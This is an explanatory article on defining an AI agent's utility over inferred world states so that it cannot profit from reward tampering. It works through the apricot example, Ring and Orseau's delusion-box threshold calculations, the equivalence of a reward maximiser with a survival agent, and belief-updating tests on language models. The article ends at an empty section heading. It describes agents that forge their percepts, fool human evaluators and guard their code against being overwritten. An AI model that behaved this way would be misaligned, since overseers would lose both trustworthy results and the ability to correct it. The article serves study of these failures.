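# Defining an agent's utility over inferred environment states instead of raw percepts

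## How an agent that values its percepts is led to control them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions by some measure of success. Many designs compute that measure from the incoming information itself. The best-known kind, the reinforcement-learning agent, maximises a number called reward that arrives with its sensor data. Under state-based utility, the designer instead defines success as a condition of the world outside the agent. The agent uses its data only as evidence to infer what condition the world is probably in, then scores that condition.

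Defining utility over inferred environment states is a response to the problem that an agent that maximises a signal has a reason to take control of it and neglect whatever it was supposed to indicate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) offered state-based utility as a remedy for agents that have to learn what their world is like. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) kept the reward signal but had the agent treat it as evidence about a utility function it does not yet know. Research agendas from about the same time listed the underlying problem, how to direct an agent at something in its environment instead of at its own inputs, as open. All of this work rests on a fairly exact argument about why agents that value their inputs go wrong.

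### An apricot on a plate

*Environmental goals*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes an agent whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. A video camera shows the agent the room. A human observer presses a button whenever there seems to be an apricot on the plate, and the button sends the agent a reward of 1. As long as the observer sees correctly and the button works, learning to make the reward 1 instead of 0 is the same as learning to put apricots on plates.

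Arbital lists four ways an agent can get its reward without a real apricot. It can make fake apricots that fool the observer, gain control of the physical button, alter the connection between the button and the signal the agent receives, or take over the input channel altogether. Fake apricots work only if they deceive a person, but an agent that rewires its own input doesn't need anyone to make a mistake. The designers had relied on there being only one effective way to get the reward, and a more capable agent has more ways to get it.

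Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess-playing agent that gets reward 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the agent is moderately intelligent, this reward makes it try to win. A sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it can modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward. Because greater ability makes the behaviour worse, the problem has drawn more attention from people who think about very capable systems than from people who train weak ones.

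The common name for this is wireheading: obtaining the signal of success by acting on the signal instead of doing the task. The name refers to electrodes implanted in the brain. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that current passed through such electrodes worked as a reward for rats. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits that paper with transforming the scientific understanding of motivation and reward. In later experiments, rats that could choose between stimulating themselves and eating chose the stimulation, even to the point of starvation. The word "wirehead" comes from a 1969 story by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven about people with such implants, and writers on AI adopted it.

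The starving rat has become a stock image, but the biology is less settled than the image suggests. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that rats under continuous stimulation of the same reward pathway for up to six weeks lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight while the stimulation continued. The rats received the current regardless of what they did, so the finding is more relevant to how stimulation affects appetite than to how a rat behaves when it controls the current with a lever. The argument about artificial agents follows from the definition of the agent and doesn't depend on the rat studies. Stating that definition requires some notation.

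### Actions, percepts and beliefs

At each time step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *o*ₜ. The apricot agent's actions are arm movements, and each percept *o*ₜ = (*õ*ₜ, *r*ₜ) consists of a camera frame *õ*ₜ and a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. The history *h* is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. We write *ha* for the history *h* followed by the action *a*, and *hao* for *ha* followed by the percept *o*.

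The history is the only information the agent has. The environment state, *s*, is the situation outside the agent, including where the apricots are, whether the thing on the plate is fruit or wax, what the observer believes, and where the cable from the button runs. Most of this is hidden from the agent, and different states can produce the same percept. For example, a good wax apricot and a real one give the same camera frame and the same button press.

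To choose well, the agent needs beliefs about how its actions lead to percepts. The standard treatment represents each possible environment as a program *q* that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Before any experience, the agent gives each program a prior probability ρ(*q*). As it acts, it discards any program that would have responded to its actions with different percepts from those it observed, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For deterministic programs, this is all Bayesian updating requires, and mixtures of such programs cover noisy environments.

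Suppose the apricot agent considers three possible worlds. In the first, with prior 1/2, only real apricots bring reward. In the second, with prior 1/4, wax apricots work too. In the third, also with prior 1/4, the button is broken and nothing brings reward. The agent puts a real apricot on the plate and receives a reward of 1. The third world predicted 0, so the agent rules it out, and the probabilities of the other two rise from 1/2 and 1/4 to 2/3 and 1/3. Using more real apricots won't change these probabilities, because both worlds predict the same percepts. The agent can only tell them apart by trying a wax apricot. It can therefore behave as intended for a long time while still considering it possible that a shortcut exists.

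The last ingredient is a utility function *u*, which gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent cannot know which history will come about, so it maximises expected utility, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Two equations define this:

*v*(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(*hao*)

*v*(*h*) = *w* · *u*(*h*) + maxₐ *v*(*ha*)

The first line gives the value of taking action *a*, which is the sum, over every percept that could follow, of the percept's probability times the value of the history it would lead to. The second gives the value of a history, which is its utility times a weight *w* for how much that time step counts, plus the value of the best action available from there. Each line refers to the other, so together they cover each future step until the weights fall to zero. The agent takes the action with the highest *v*(*ha*). For a reinforcement-learning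 agent, *u*(*h*) is the latest reward, and the weight might be 1 for the next *m* steps and 0 after that.

AIXI is the idealised reward maximiser of this kind. Hutter, who devised it, defines it in one line in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run. A program of length ℓ bits gets prior weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler worlds count for more, and AIXI plans for the highest expected total reward over its lifetime. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by that prior, though some may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is incomputable, so no machine can run it exactly, and it serves as a mathematical standard of comparison. Because it considers only computable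 environments, no world it considers contains AIXI itself. It therefore cannot represent itself as an object in its environment, with a cable that something else there might reach.

### The delusion box

Real agents are part of their environment. Starting from this fact, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers what an agent patterned on AIXI would do if it could alter its own inputs. The paper splits the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which emits a percept *o*ᵉ. The other part, called a delusion box, applies a function *d* to that percept, so the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ).

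The agent writes the box's program itself, as part of each action *a* = (*d*, *a*ᵉ), where *d* is the program the box runs at that step and *a*ᵉ is an action for the inner environment. The box starts with the identity function, so an agent that never changes the program receives the inner environment's percepts unaltered. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot access the box's program.

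The box stands for any mechanism by which an agent can rewrite its own percepts before they reach it, such as a line of code in a sensor driver or a picture held up in front of a camera. Everitt and Hutter distinguish the inner reward, which the evaluator emits (here, the press of the button), from the observed reward, which reaches the agent. If *d* replaces every reward with 1, the observed reward is 1 whatever the observer does. The narrow form of this model does not cover the wax apricot, which corrupts the inner reward at its source without altering the agent's percepts.

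A reward maximiser does not know at first that its actions come in two parts, so whether it uses the box depends on the probability it assigns to a delusion box existing, written P(DB). Ring and Orseau compare the average reward per step that the agent can expect with and without using the box.

Take using it first. If the box exists, the agent programs it to output reward 1 and receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, the attempt may achieve nothing, but rewards are never below 0. So using the box is worth at least

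P(DB) · 1 + (1 − P(DB)) · 0 = P(DB).

Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. Let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work in a world that contains a box. In a world without one, grant it the best conceivable result, a reward of 1 at every step. Then not using the box is worth at most

P(DB) · *r* + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB)(1 − *r*).

The agent is sure to use the box once the first quantity exceeds the second:

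P(DB) > 1 − P(DB)(1 − *r*)

P(DB) + P(DB)(1 − *r*) > 1

P(DB) · (2 − *r*) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − *r*).

The threshold is one half if honest work brings an average reward of 0, two thirds (1/1.5) if it brings 0.5, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. A higher average reward from honest work delays the switch, but only an average of 1 prevents it, because the threshold is below 1 for any *r* below 1.

These figures are upper limits on the probability at which the agent switches to the box, because the calculation strongly favours honest work by assuming it earns a perfect score in every world without a box. If the agent expects 0.5 from honest work in those worlds too, honest work is worth 0.5 overall, and the agent chooses the box once P(DB) exceeds one half. If the agent would also still get 0.5 after trying for a box that doesn't exist, any P(DB) above zero is enough.

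*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement-learning agents, includes a gridworld, a board of tiles where an agent moves around collecting rewards. One tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of roughly 10^16, the largest number the software can safely handle and far more than the agent could collect otherwise. The tile was included to illustrate the argument, so the demonstration does not settle whether trained systems maximise reward in this way.

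According to *Delusion Box*, an entry on GreaterWrong, which mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before the box made the idea precise that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, would not prevent this, because using the box is an improvement by the agent's own utility function.

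### Agents that seek goals, predictions or knowledge

Ring and Orseau ran the same test on three agents that receive no reward. The results help show whether reward is the cause, and whether an agent with a proper goal would behave better.

Their goal-seeking agent has a utility function *u*(*h*) that is 1 at the step where the agent reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. The weight *w* halves with each step, so reaching the goal sooner is worth more. For the apricot agent, the goal might be that an apricot appears on the plate in the camera frame. Because this goal is a function of the percepts, some sequence of percepts satisfies it whatever is on the plate. Let *n* be the length of the shortest such sequence, and let *l* be the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal without the box. Programming the box to play the short sequence is worth at least P(DB) · 2^−*n*, and working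 without it is worth at most 2^−*l*, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2^(*n*−*l*). If a single forged frame is enough and fetching a real apricot takes ten steps, the threshold is 2^−9, about one fifth of one per cent. With these numbers, the goal-seeking agent starts using the box at a much lower P(DB) than the reward-seeking agent does, because its utility favours speed and forgery is faster. This advantage disappears only when fetching a real apricot is as fast as forging the frame.

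The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 each time it correctly predicts its next percept, so it benefits from making its percepts easy to predict. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) mistakes before it identifies the true environment *q*, where ρ(*q*) is that environment's prior probability. If the prior is 2^−100, that means about a hundred mistakes. The class of all environments that contain a delusion box has a far larger prior, say 1/8, so the agent needs only about three mistakes to settle on that class. It therefore becomes confident that it has a box long before it understands the room. From then on, its best policy is to have the box output something monotonous, such as an unchanging grey frame, and to predict grey forever, because true camera frames could only cause errors.

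The knowledge-seeking agent is almost the reverse. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior weight of all the environments that still fit the history. It gains by ruling environments out, so it learns most from percepts it could not predict. The box is of little help with this. If the agent programs it to show a grey frame, every world with a delusion box would show the same frame, so the frame rules none of them out and ρ(*h*) can never fall below their combined weight. Frames from the real camera can bring ρ(*h*) much lower, towards the weight of the one true environment, because they separate worlds with fruit in the kitchen from worlds without. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, which leaves room for occasional use, since the agent might well learn something from trying it out.

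This conclusion is more limited than the other three. It concerns the optimal agent, which already knows how its environment works, and Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning version to act similarly. It also depends on what the box can do. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states two conditions: the programs in the box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent must be unable to predict its environment. The first condition matters because pure noise is as unpredictable as a percept can be, so an agent that counts eliminated hypotheses would find a random-number generator in the box very attractive. The original set-up excludes this because the box computes a fixed function of its input.

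Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best candidate for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, while designers need a way to avoid self-delusion in agents built for the many purposes people have. The objection seems right, since a knowledge-seeking agent would put an apricot on the plate only if it expected to learn something from it.

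### What the arguments assume

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for something more rigorous. Hibbard likewise remarks that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He also notes that they apply beyond AIXI. They hold for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so a different prior would not help.

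The argument depends mostly on two premises. One is that the agent can come to believe that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as the argument requires. This assumption may not hold, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI explores only where it expects the information to be useful, and stops when it is sufficiently certain about its environment. An agent that earns a good reward without the box and gives the box a low enough probability might never run the experiment that would change its mind, much as the apricot agent with its real apricots never learned about wax. But this protection lasts only as long as the agent's ignorance, and an agent that models the physical world well will understand its own cables without having to discover them by accident.

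The other premise is that the agent's utility depends on its percepts alone. The agent can read the reward, the goal and the correct prediction off its inputs. (A utility function of the whole history, which also includes actions, is a somewhat different matter.) The word "delusion" is therefore a little misleading, because the reward maximiser need not hold any false beliefs. It can know that the plate is empty, that the observer has pressed nothing, and that the 1 it receives comes from its own program. It also correctly forecasts that the box will deliver 1. The fault is in its utility function, which does not refer to the plate.

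Everitt and Hutter compare this with the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine offers the most pleasant delusions imaginable but makes its user useless to the real world. They observe that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, while an agent whose utility is a function of the environment state would not.

### Why the reward maximiser then protects itself

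*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives a reason to doubt that an agent would be harmless once its reward is fixed at 1, even though it has what it was built to get. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. The code is now part of the inner environment, although an infinitely fast outside device still executes it, and each action includes a third part that describes the agent at the next step. An agent whose code can change can lose the ability to pursue its utility function, and in that sense it can die.

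For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at every step where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. They show that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser with a delusion box is the same as the survival agent.

In the simplified case, the agent's code can only be the original reward maximiser or a "simpleton" that repeats one fixed action for ever and sets the box to output 0. The percept also has enough room for the agent to keep receiving everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, alongside the reward it has forged.

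While its code is intact, the optimal agent sets the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1. If something has overwritten the code, the simpleton is in charge and the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps where the code is intact, so the two agents maximise the same quantity. They also weight future steps in the same way, so they act alike. Once the agent has secured the reward, it only has to plan for how many steps it will survive to collect it.

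Once the agent in the apricot room has forged its reward, it no longer needs the fruit, but it still needs the camera to see whether anyone is walking towards the computer. Ring and Orseau compare the agent's condition with human drug use, but note that the agent does not lose its ability to reason or to take in information about the world.

In a list of questions about how AIXI would behave in human society, Hutter asks whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system. He says it likely would not, because it would then die and collect little long-term reward, though he refers readers to Ring and Orseau for a different view. His reasoning holds if tampering makes the agent neglect itself, as it did the rats that stopped eating. It does not apply to an agent that can forge one part of its percept and keep the rest, because such an agent can get the reward and still look after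 itself.

It is unclear how far the equivalence extends beyond the simplified case. Ring and Orseau claim that it holds "under reasonable circumstances" and think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour in the limit. The proof depends on the forged reward stopping when the agent's code changes. If the box kept delivering 1 after the agent was gone, and the agent's utility function counted those rewards, the agent would lose nothing by being overwritten. Real mechanisms could be of either kind. A sensor stuck at its maximum might stay that way without anyone maintaining it, or it might work only until a technician notices the fault.

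A survival agent would be cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent finds that environment probable enough, it never takes the action again, so it would never discover that the danger had passed. It would normally leave the delusion box alone, because true percepts help it foresee threats.

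The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder problem, because to satisfy their utility functions they have to replace the percepts that would warn them of danger. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If it could reach its goal safely enough without the box, it might do that instead. The prediction-seeking agent risks a prediction error whenever it observes the real world, but without observing it, the agent cannot tell what is about to overwrite it.

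The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact to keep learning, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid. It does not become a survival agent, because it also needs percepts that it could not have predicted, and to get those it has to deal with the world outside the box.

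## Valuing observation histories and valuing environment states

An agent whose utility depends only on its percepts can do best by forging them. A designer who wants to avoid this has to change the argument of the utility function, meaning the thing to which the function assigns a number. In the apricot room there are four candidates:

- **The latest percept.** Utility is 1 if the current camera frame shows an apricot on the plate.
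- **The whole history.** Utility depends on every action and percept so far, so an apricot frame can count for nothing if the agent has just held a picture up to the lens.
- **The environment state.** Utility is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate, whatever the camera shows.
- **The belief state.** Utility depends on the probability the agent assigns to there being an apricot on the plate.

The agent never has direct access to the environment state, so it can apply a utility function over states only through its beliefs, which it computes from its history. Every agent that values states therefore also values histories. Starting with agents whose utility functions take histories directly makes it easier to see what the designer gains by writing the function over states.

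### Utility functions over histories

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objects that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, a goal that people do not share. One alternative in the paper is the observation-utility maximiser, an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function over complete interaction histories. The designer writes this function in advance.

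Early readers objected that this was still a reward maximiser, since one could define the final reward as the utility of the history and set all earlier rewards to zero. Dewey replied that reward in reinforcement learning is part of the percept. The environment produces it, so nobody can fix its value by definition, and an agent that expects a person to send it reward tomorrow has a reason to influence that person. An observation-utility maximiser scores possible futures with its current utility function. It gains nothing by rewriting that function, because the current function assigns no extra utility to a future in which a different function returns high numbers.

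This removes one incentive to tamper, but the agent can still gain by fooling the camera. If the function gives 1 to every history that ends with an apricot frame, an agent can get 1 by holding up a picture. Dewey shows that any agent can be written in this form, so the definition doesn't exclude any behaviour. If an agent chooses each action by applying a fixed rule *A* to its history, we can define a utility function that gives a history 1 if every action in it is the one *A* would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly like the original, so if the original wireheads, the copy does too.

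In 2012, contributors to the forum LessWrong applied the idea to AIXI. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over the sequence of actions and observations. Because the sequence includes actions, the function can penalise actions that look like tampering. But the penalties have to cover every method of forgery, since the agent will use any method they miss if it increases utility.

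A follow-up on the forum changed the argument of the function. AIXI normally combines its candidate programs into one probability for each sequence of percepts, and then scores the sequence. The follow-up has the agent score each program directly, together with the agent's actions, and only then take the average. For a fixed sequence of actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ, the value is

Σ ρ(*q* | *h*) · *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ), summed over all programs *q*.

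A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in that world, including events the agent cannot see. *U* can therefore give different scores to two worlds that send the same percepts. After succeeding with a real apricot, the apricot agent gave probability 2/3 to the world where only real apricots bring reward and 1/3 to the world where wax ones work too. A reward maximiser with these beliefs expects a reward of 1/3 from putting a wax apricot on the plate. Under a *U* that counts only real fruit, the wax apricot is worth 0 in both worlds, whether or not the observer presses the button. Such a *U* is difficult to write because it must be able to find an apricot in any program, including programs nobody has read.

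### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, rigorously define AIXI with a general utility function over histories, which need not depend on reward. They are motivated partly by safety. They write that maximising reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose, so it is reasonable to look for agents whose goals a user can specify.

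Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing percepts after a finite time, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. Suppose the only possibilities are an apricot frame and an empty plate, and AIXI gives them 0.6 and 0.3. Wyeth and Hutter call the missing 0.1 semimeasure loss. With a general utility function, the agent's expected utility depends on how the designer treats this loss, so the treatment affects what the agent values.

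Researchers usually interpret the missing 0.1 as a chance of death, meaning that the interaction ends there. The utility function then has to cover histories that stop. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it is equally natural to interpret the gap as total ignorance about what comes next. The 0.1 could then belong to any continuation, so the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. To get a single number, they use the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities do not add up to 1. For these hypotheses, it equals the lowest expected utility across the set, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses don't specify.

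If 0 is the lowest possible reward, both readings give the same value for total reward, because the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros and adds exactly as much as death does. They can differ when every reward is above 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where action 1 brings a reward of 1, while action 2 brings a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction instead. Step *t* has weight 2^−*t*. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If silence means death, always taking action 2 is worth

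2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

because the weight and the chance of having survived both halve at every step. The agent plays safe.

If silence means ignorance, the worst that can follow it is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, since the environment has no lower reward. The agent then counts on at least 1 per step, which is worth 1 in total. It also counts on an extra 1 whenever the reward of 2 arrives, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this reading gives action 2 a higher value. That value, 4/3, is high enough to reverse the agent's choice.

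Negative rewards are a problem for the death reading because ending the interaction also ends the losses. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in such agents. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The ignorance reading has a computational advantage because, for suitable utility functions, an algorithm can approximate the expected utility from below, which is not generally possible under the death reading.

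Both readings require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future can make only a small difference. Without this there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent gets 1 − 1/*t* for taking a certain action for the first time at step *t*, with no discounting. The agent always gets more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. Discounting prevents this. If each step is worth at most 1 and the weights are multiplied by 0.9 at each step, everything after the first hundred steps can change the total by less than 0.0003, out of a maximum of 10.

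Wyeth and Hutter's agent still values histories, so its protection against forged percepts is only as good as the utility function someone gives it. One practical difference between histories and states appears when percepts stop. If someone unplugs the apricot agent, its history ends, and a utility function over histories needs a convention for that case. The apricot is still on the plate, and a utility function over states can score that, provided the agent's model of the room extends beyond its last percept.

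### Why a known forgery gains nothing

An agent with a utility function over states, which Everitt and Hutter call a utility agent, cannot observe the state it is in. It has to average over the states that might lie behind its history:

*u*(*h*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *h*) · *u*(*s*).

Here P(*s* | *h*) is the probability that the agent's environment model assigns to state *s* after history *h*. Once the model and the utility function are fixed, the right-hand side depends only on *h*. A sceptic can argue that nothing has changed, because the agent learns about the world only through its sensors. It can therefore maximise only its own estimate, and it might be able to forge that estimate as easily as it forges a camera frame.

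Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, had dealt with the same puzzle in 1994. Their subject was the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of planning in which the environment has hidden states. Each action moves the environment between states with known probabilities, and each state produces observations with known probabilities. The agent keeps a belief state *b*, which gives a probability to every hidden state. After action *a* and observation *o*, it computes the new probability of state *s*′ by Bayes' rule:

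*b*′(*s*′) = P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*) / P(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum gives the probability that the action led to *s*′. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that are more likely to produce the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The reward for a belief state is the average reward of the hidden states, weighted by the probability the belief state assigns to each. Cassandra and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem strange, because the agent appears to get reward simply for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the way the agent updates its beliefs prevents it from purposely deluding itself.

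Suppose the agent has history *h* and takes action *a*, and let *s* be the state that results. Before the next percept arrives, its expected utility is *u*(*ha*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *ha*) · *u*(*s*). After percept *o* it will be *u*(*hao*). The average of this later value, over all the percepts that might arrive, is

Σₒ P(*o* | *ha*) · *u*(*hao*)

= Σₒ P(*o* | *ha*) · Σₛ P(*s* | *hao*) · *u*(*s*)

= Σₛ *u*(*s*) · Σₒ P(*s*, *o* | *ha*)

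= Σₛ *u*(*s*) · P(*s* | *ha*)

= *u*(*ha*).

The second line substitutes the definition of *u*(*hao*). The third follows because the probability of a percept times the probability of a state given that percept is their joint probability. Summing over all percepts then gives the probability of the state.

This is the law of total expectation, or law of iterated expectations. The LessWrong article *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes it as a balance in which a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must offset a large chance of weak evidence in the other. An agent's next percept may raise its estimate, but the agent cannot expect the estimate to rise on average.

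The agent can still increase *u*(*ha*) by choosing a different action that makes good states more likely. True percepts are still useful because they help with later choices. For example, if the agent sees a frame of an empty plate, it can try again. It learns nothing from a frame it has forged, so the forgery brings no gain and may leave the agent worse off if it blocks the view of the plate.

Expected state utility is a special kind of function of history, because its value after an action equals the probability-weighted average of its values after the percepts that could follow. A utility function based on the latest frame doesn't have this property. It can give 1 to a history that ends in a forged frame even though the agent believed, both before and after seeing the frame, that the plate was probably empty.

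A reward based on beliefs has the protection described here only if it is the average of a utility over states. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 when the agent's probability for an apricot is above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. An agent with a probability of 0.5 gets 0. If it then makes an observation that will move its probability to 0.95 or 0.05 with equal chance, its average reward rises to 0.5, although the plate has not changed.

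### Placing an apricot or holding up a picture

Suppose the apricot agent can either try to place an apricot on the plate, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or hold a picture of an apricot in front of the camera. The picture makes the camera certain to show an apricot, but leaves the probability of a real one on the plate at 0.05, the chance that somebody has already put one there. Without the picture, the camera shows an apricot 95% of the time when there is one on the plate and 10% of the time when there isn't.

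A percept maximiser gets utility 1 if the frame shows an apricot. Placing an apricot on the plate has expected utility 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.10 = 0.865, and holding up the picture has expected utility 1, so the agent holds up the picture. A state maximiser gets utility 1 if there is an apricot on the plate. For this agent, placing one has expected utility 0.9 and holding up the picture has expected utility 0.05, so it places one.

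The state maximiser's later beliefs average to its earlier ones, as the identity requires. If it places the apricot and the frame shows one, its probability that there is fruit on the plate rises to 0.855/0.865, or about 0.988. If the frame shows an empty plate, the probability falls to 0.045/0.135, or one third. Weighted by how likely each frame is, these average 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9. If it holds up the picture, the frame shows an apricot whether or not there is fruit on the plate, so the probability stays at 0.05.

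| | Place the apricot | Hold up the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the frame shows an apricot | 0.865 | 1 |
| Probability of a real apricot after such a frame | 0.988 | 0.05 |
| Value to the percept maximiser | 0.865 | 1 |
| Value to the state maximiser | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The same frame leads to a belief of 0.988 in one case and 0.05 in the other. The difference comes from the agent's action, which is part of its history but not part of the frame.

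### How the protection can fail

The calculation depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: the agent remembers its action, its model includes the action's effect on its sensors, and it updates its beliefs by conditioning on what it does and perceives.

An agent needs memory because an observation often means little without the action that came before it. Cassandra and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, that can sense only whether it is in the goal, cell 2. It starts in one of the other three cells with equal probability. If it moves right and does not reach the goal, it must be in cell 1 or cell 3. If it moves right again and still does not reach the goal, it must be in cell 3. An agent that had forgotten which way it moved could not work this out.

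Suppose the apricot agent holds up the picture and then loses its record of doing so. It will assume the next frame is genuine, and its probability for an apricot will rise from 0.05 to one third. If it treats each further frame as independent evidence, a second will raise the probability to about 0.83 and a third to about 0.98. Whether this gives the agent a reason to forget depends on which beliefs its utility function uses. An agent that evaluates the plan with its present model scores it at 0.05, because it can foresee that its later belief will be wrong. An agent whose designers reward whatever belief it holds later scores the plan at about 0.98, which is better than the 0.9 it expects from placing the apricot.

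An agent may also have a wrong model of its sensors. Suppose it does not know that the picture blocks the camera. Before it lifts the picture, it gives an apricot frame a probability of only about 0.14 and expects to gain nothing by lifting. Then the frame appears every time. This could be because the picture fools the camera or because lifting the picture makes apricots appear on the plate. If the agent settles on the second explanation, it will keep lifting the picture and count each frame as a success. Its beliefs can satisfy the identity even though its model is wrong. The agent needs evidence that separates the two explanations, such as a view of the plate from another angle, and changing its utility function would not provide that.

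Conditioning is the assumption researchers have tested most directly, using large language models. A Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, meaning they don't drift in any predictable direction. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested for this property on simple synthetic data. With data resembling coin flips, the models generally satisfied it over short sequences but violated it significantly over longer ones. With data from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated it.

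He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied more realistic questions, including forecasts of events, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. They had a separate model judge how strongly each answer supported a conclusion at the start and end of the reasoning, then measured how well the starting belief predicted the change. A Bayesian's starting belief should not predict the change at all, but they found that it did across models and domains, and that models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, where the right answers later became known, a stronger tendency was associated with lower accuracy.

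The failure may be temporary in some settings. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting it with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that settled averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove that it holds.

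None of these experiments involved an agent that maximises utility over states, and the models they used are now old. But the experiments show that a learned system's beliefs can drift predictably without new evidence. If an agent's reward is its later belief, and that belief reliably rises from 0.7 to 0.8 just because the agent thinks for longer, then the agent gains 0.1 in reward without affecting the plate.

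### Rewarding only the right history

A utility function over histories can also resist forgery without reference to hidden states. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study input tampering, where an agent improperly influences the information on which its reward rule operates. They claim that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the problem. A history contains every action and observation, so the function can check whether the agent has followed that policy. It rewards the agent only until the first departure from the policy. The agent cannot gain by holding up a picture, because that is not part of the policy.

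In one gridworld example, an agent pushes diamonds into a goal area but sees only four nearby tiles. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile, as if it had taped a small picture to the camera lens. If the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going there. A function that rewards the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping gives it no reason to add fakes, and those moves are the best way to deliver the real diamond.

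The construction resembles Dewey's proof that observation-utility maximisers can copy any agent, and has little practical use for a similar reason. A designer who already knows the right policy can usually just program it in. Everitt and colleagues say that designers want a reward function that detects when the task is complete, so that the agent can search for efficient ways to do it. But a function that rewards many ways of completing the task has to evaluate the result from the observations, which the agent may be able to influence.

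The claim also has limits in principle. In random or unfamiliar environments, a policy that reliably does the task will typically exist only if the observations reveal something about how the task is going. The reward function also offers no general protection against an agent that replaces it, because the original function cannot penalise the agent after being replaced.

Everitt and colleagues add that a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward function can capture any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of using beliefs is that the designer can specify which states are good instead of listing acceptable histories. The agent then uses its model to work out how probable those states are after any history, including ones the designer never considered. Hibbard proposed doing this with a model that the agent learns itself.

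## Hibbard's utility functions computed on a learned model

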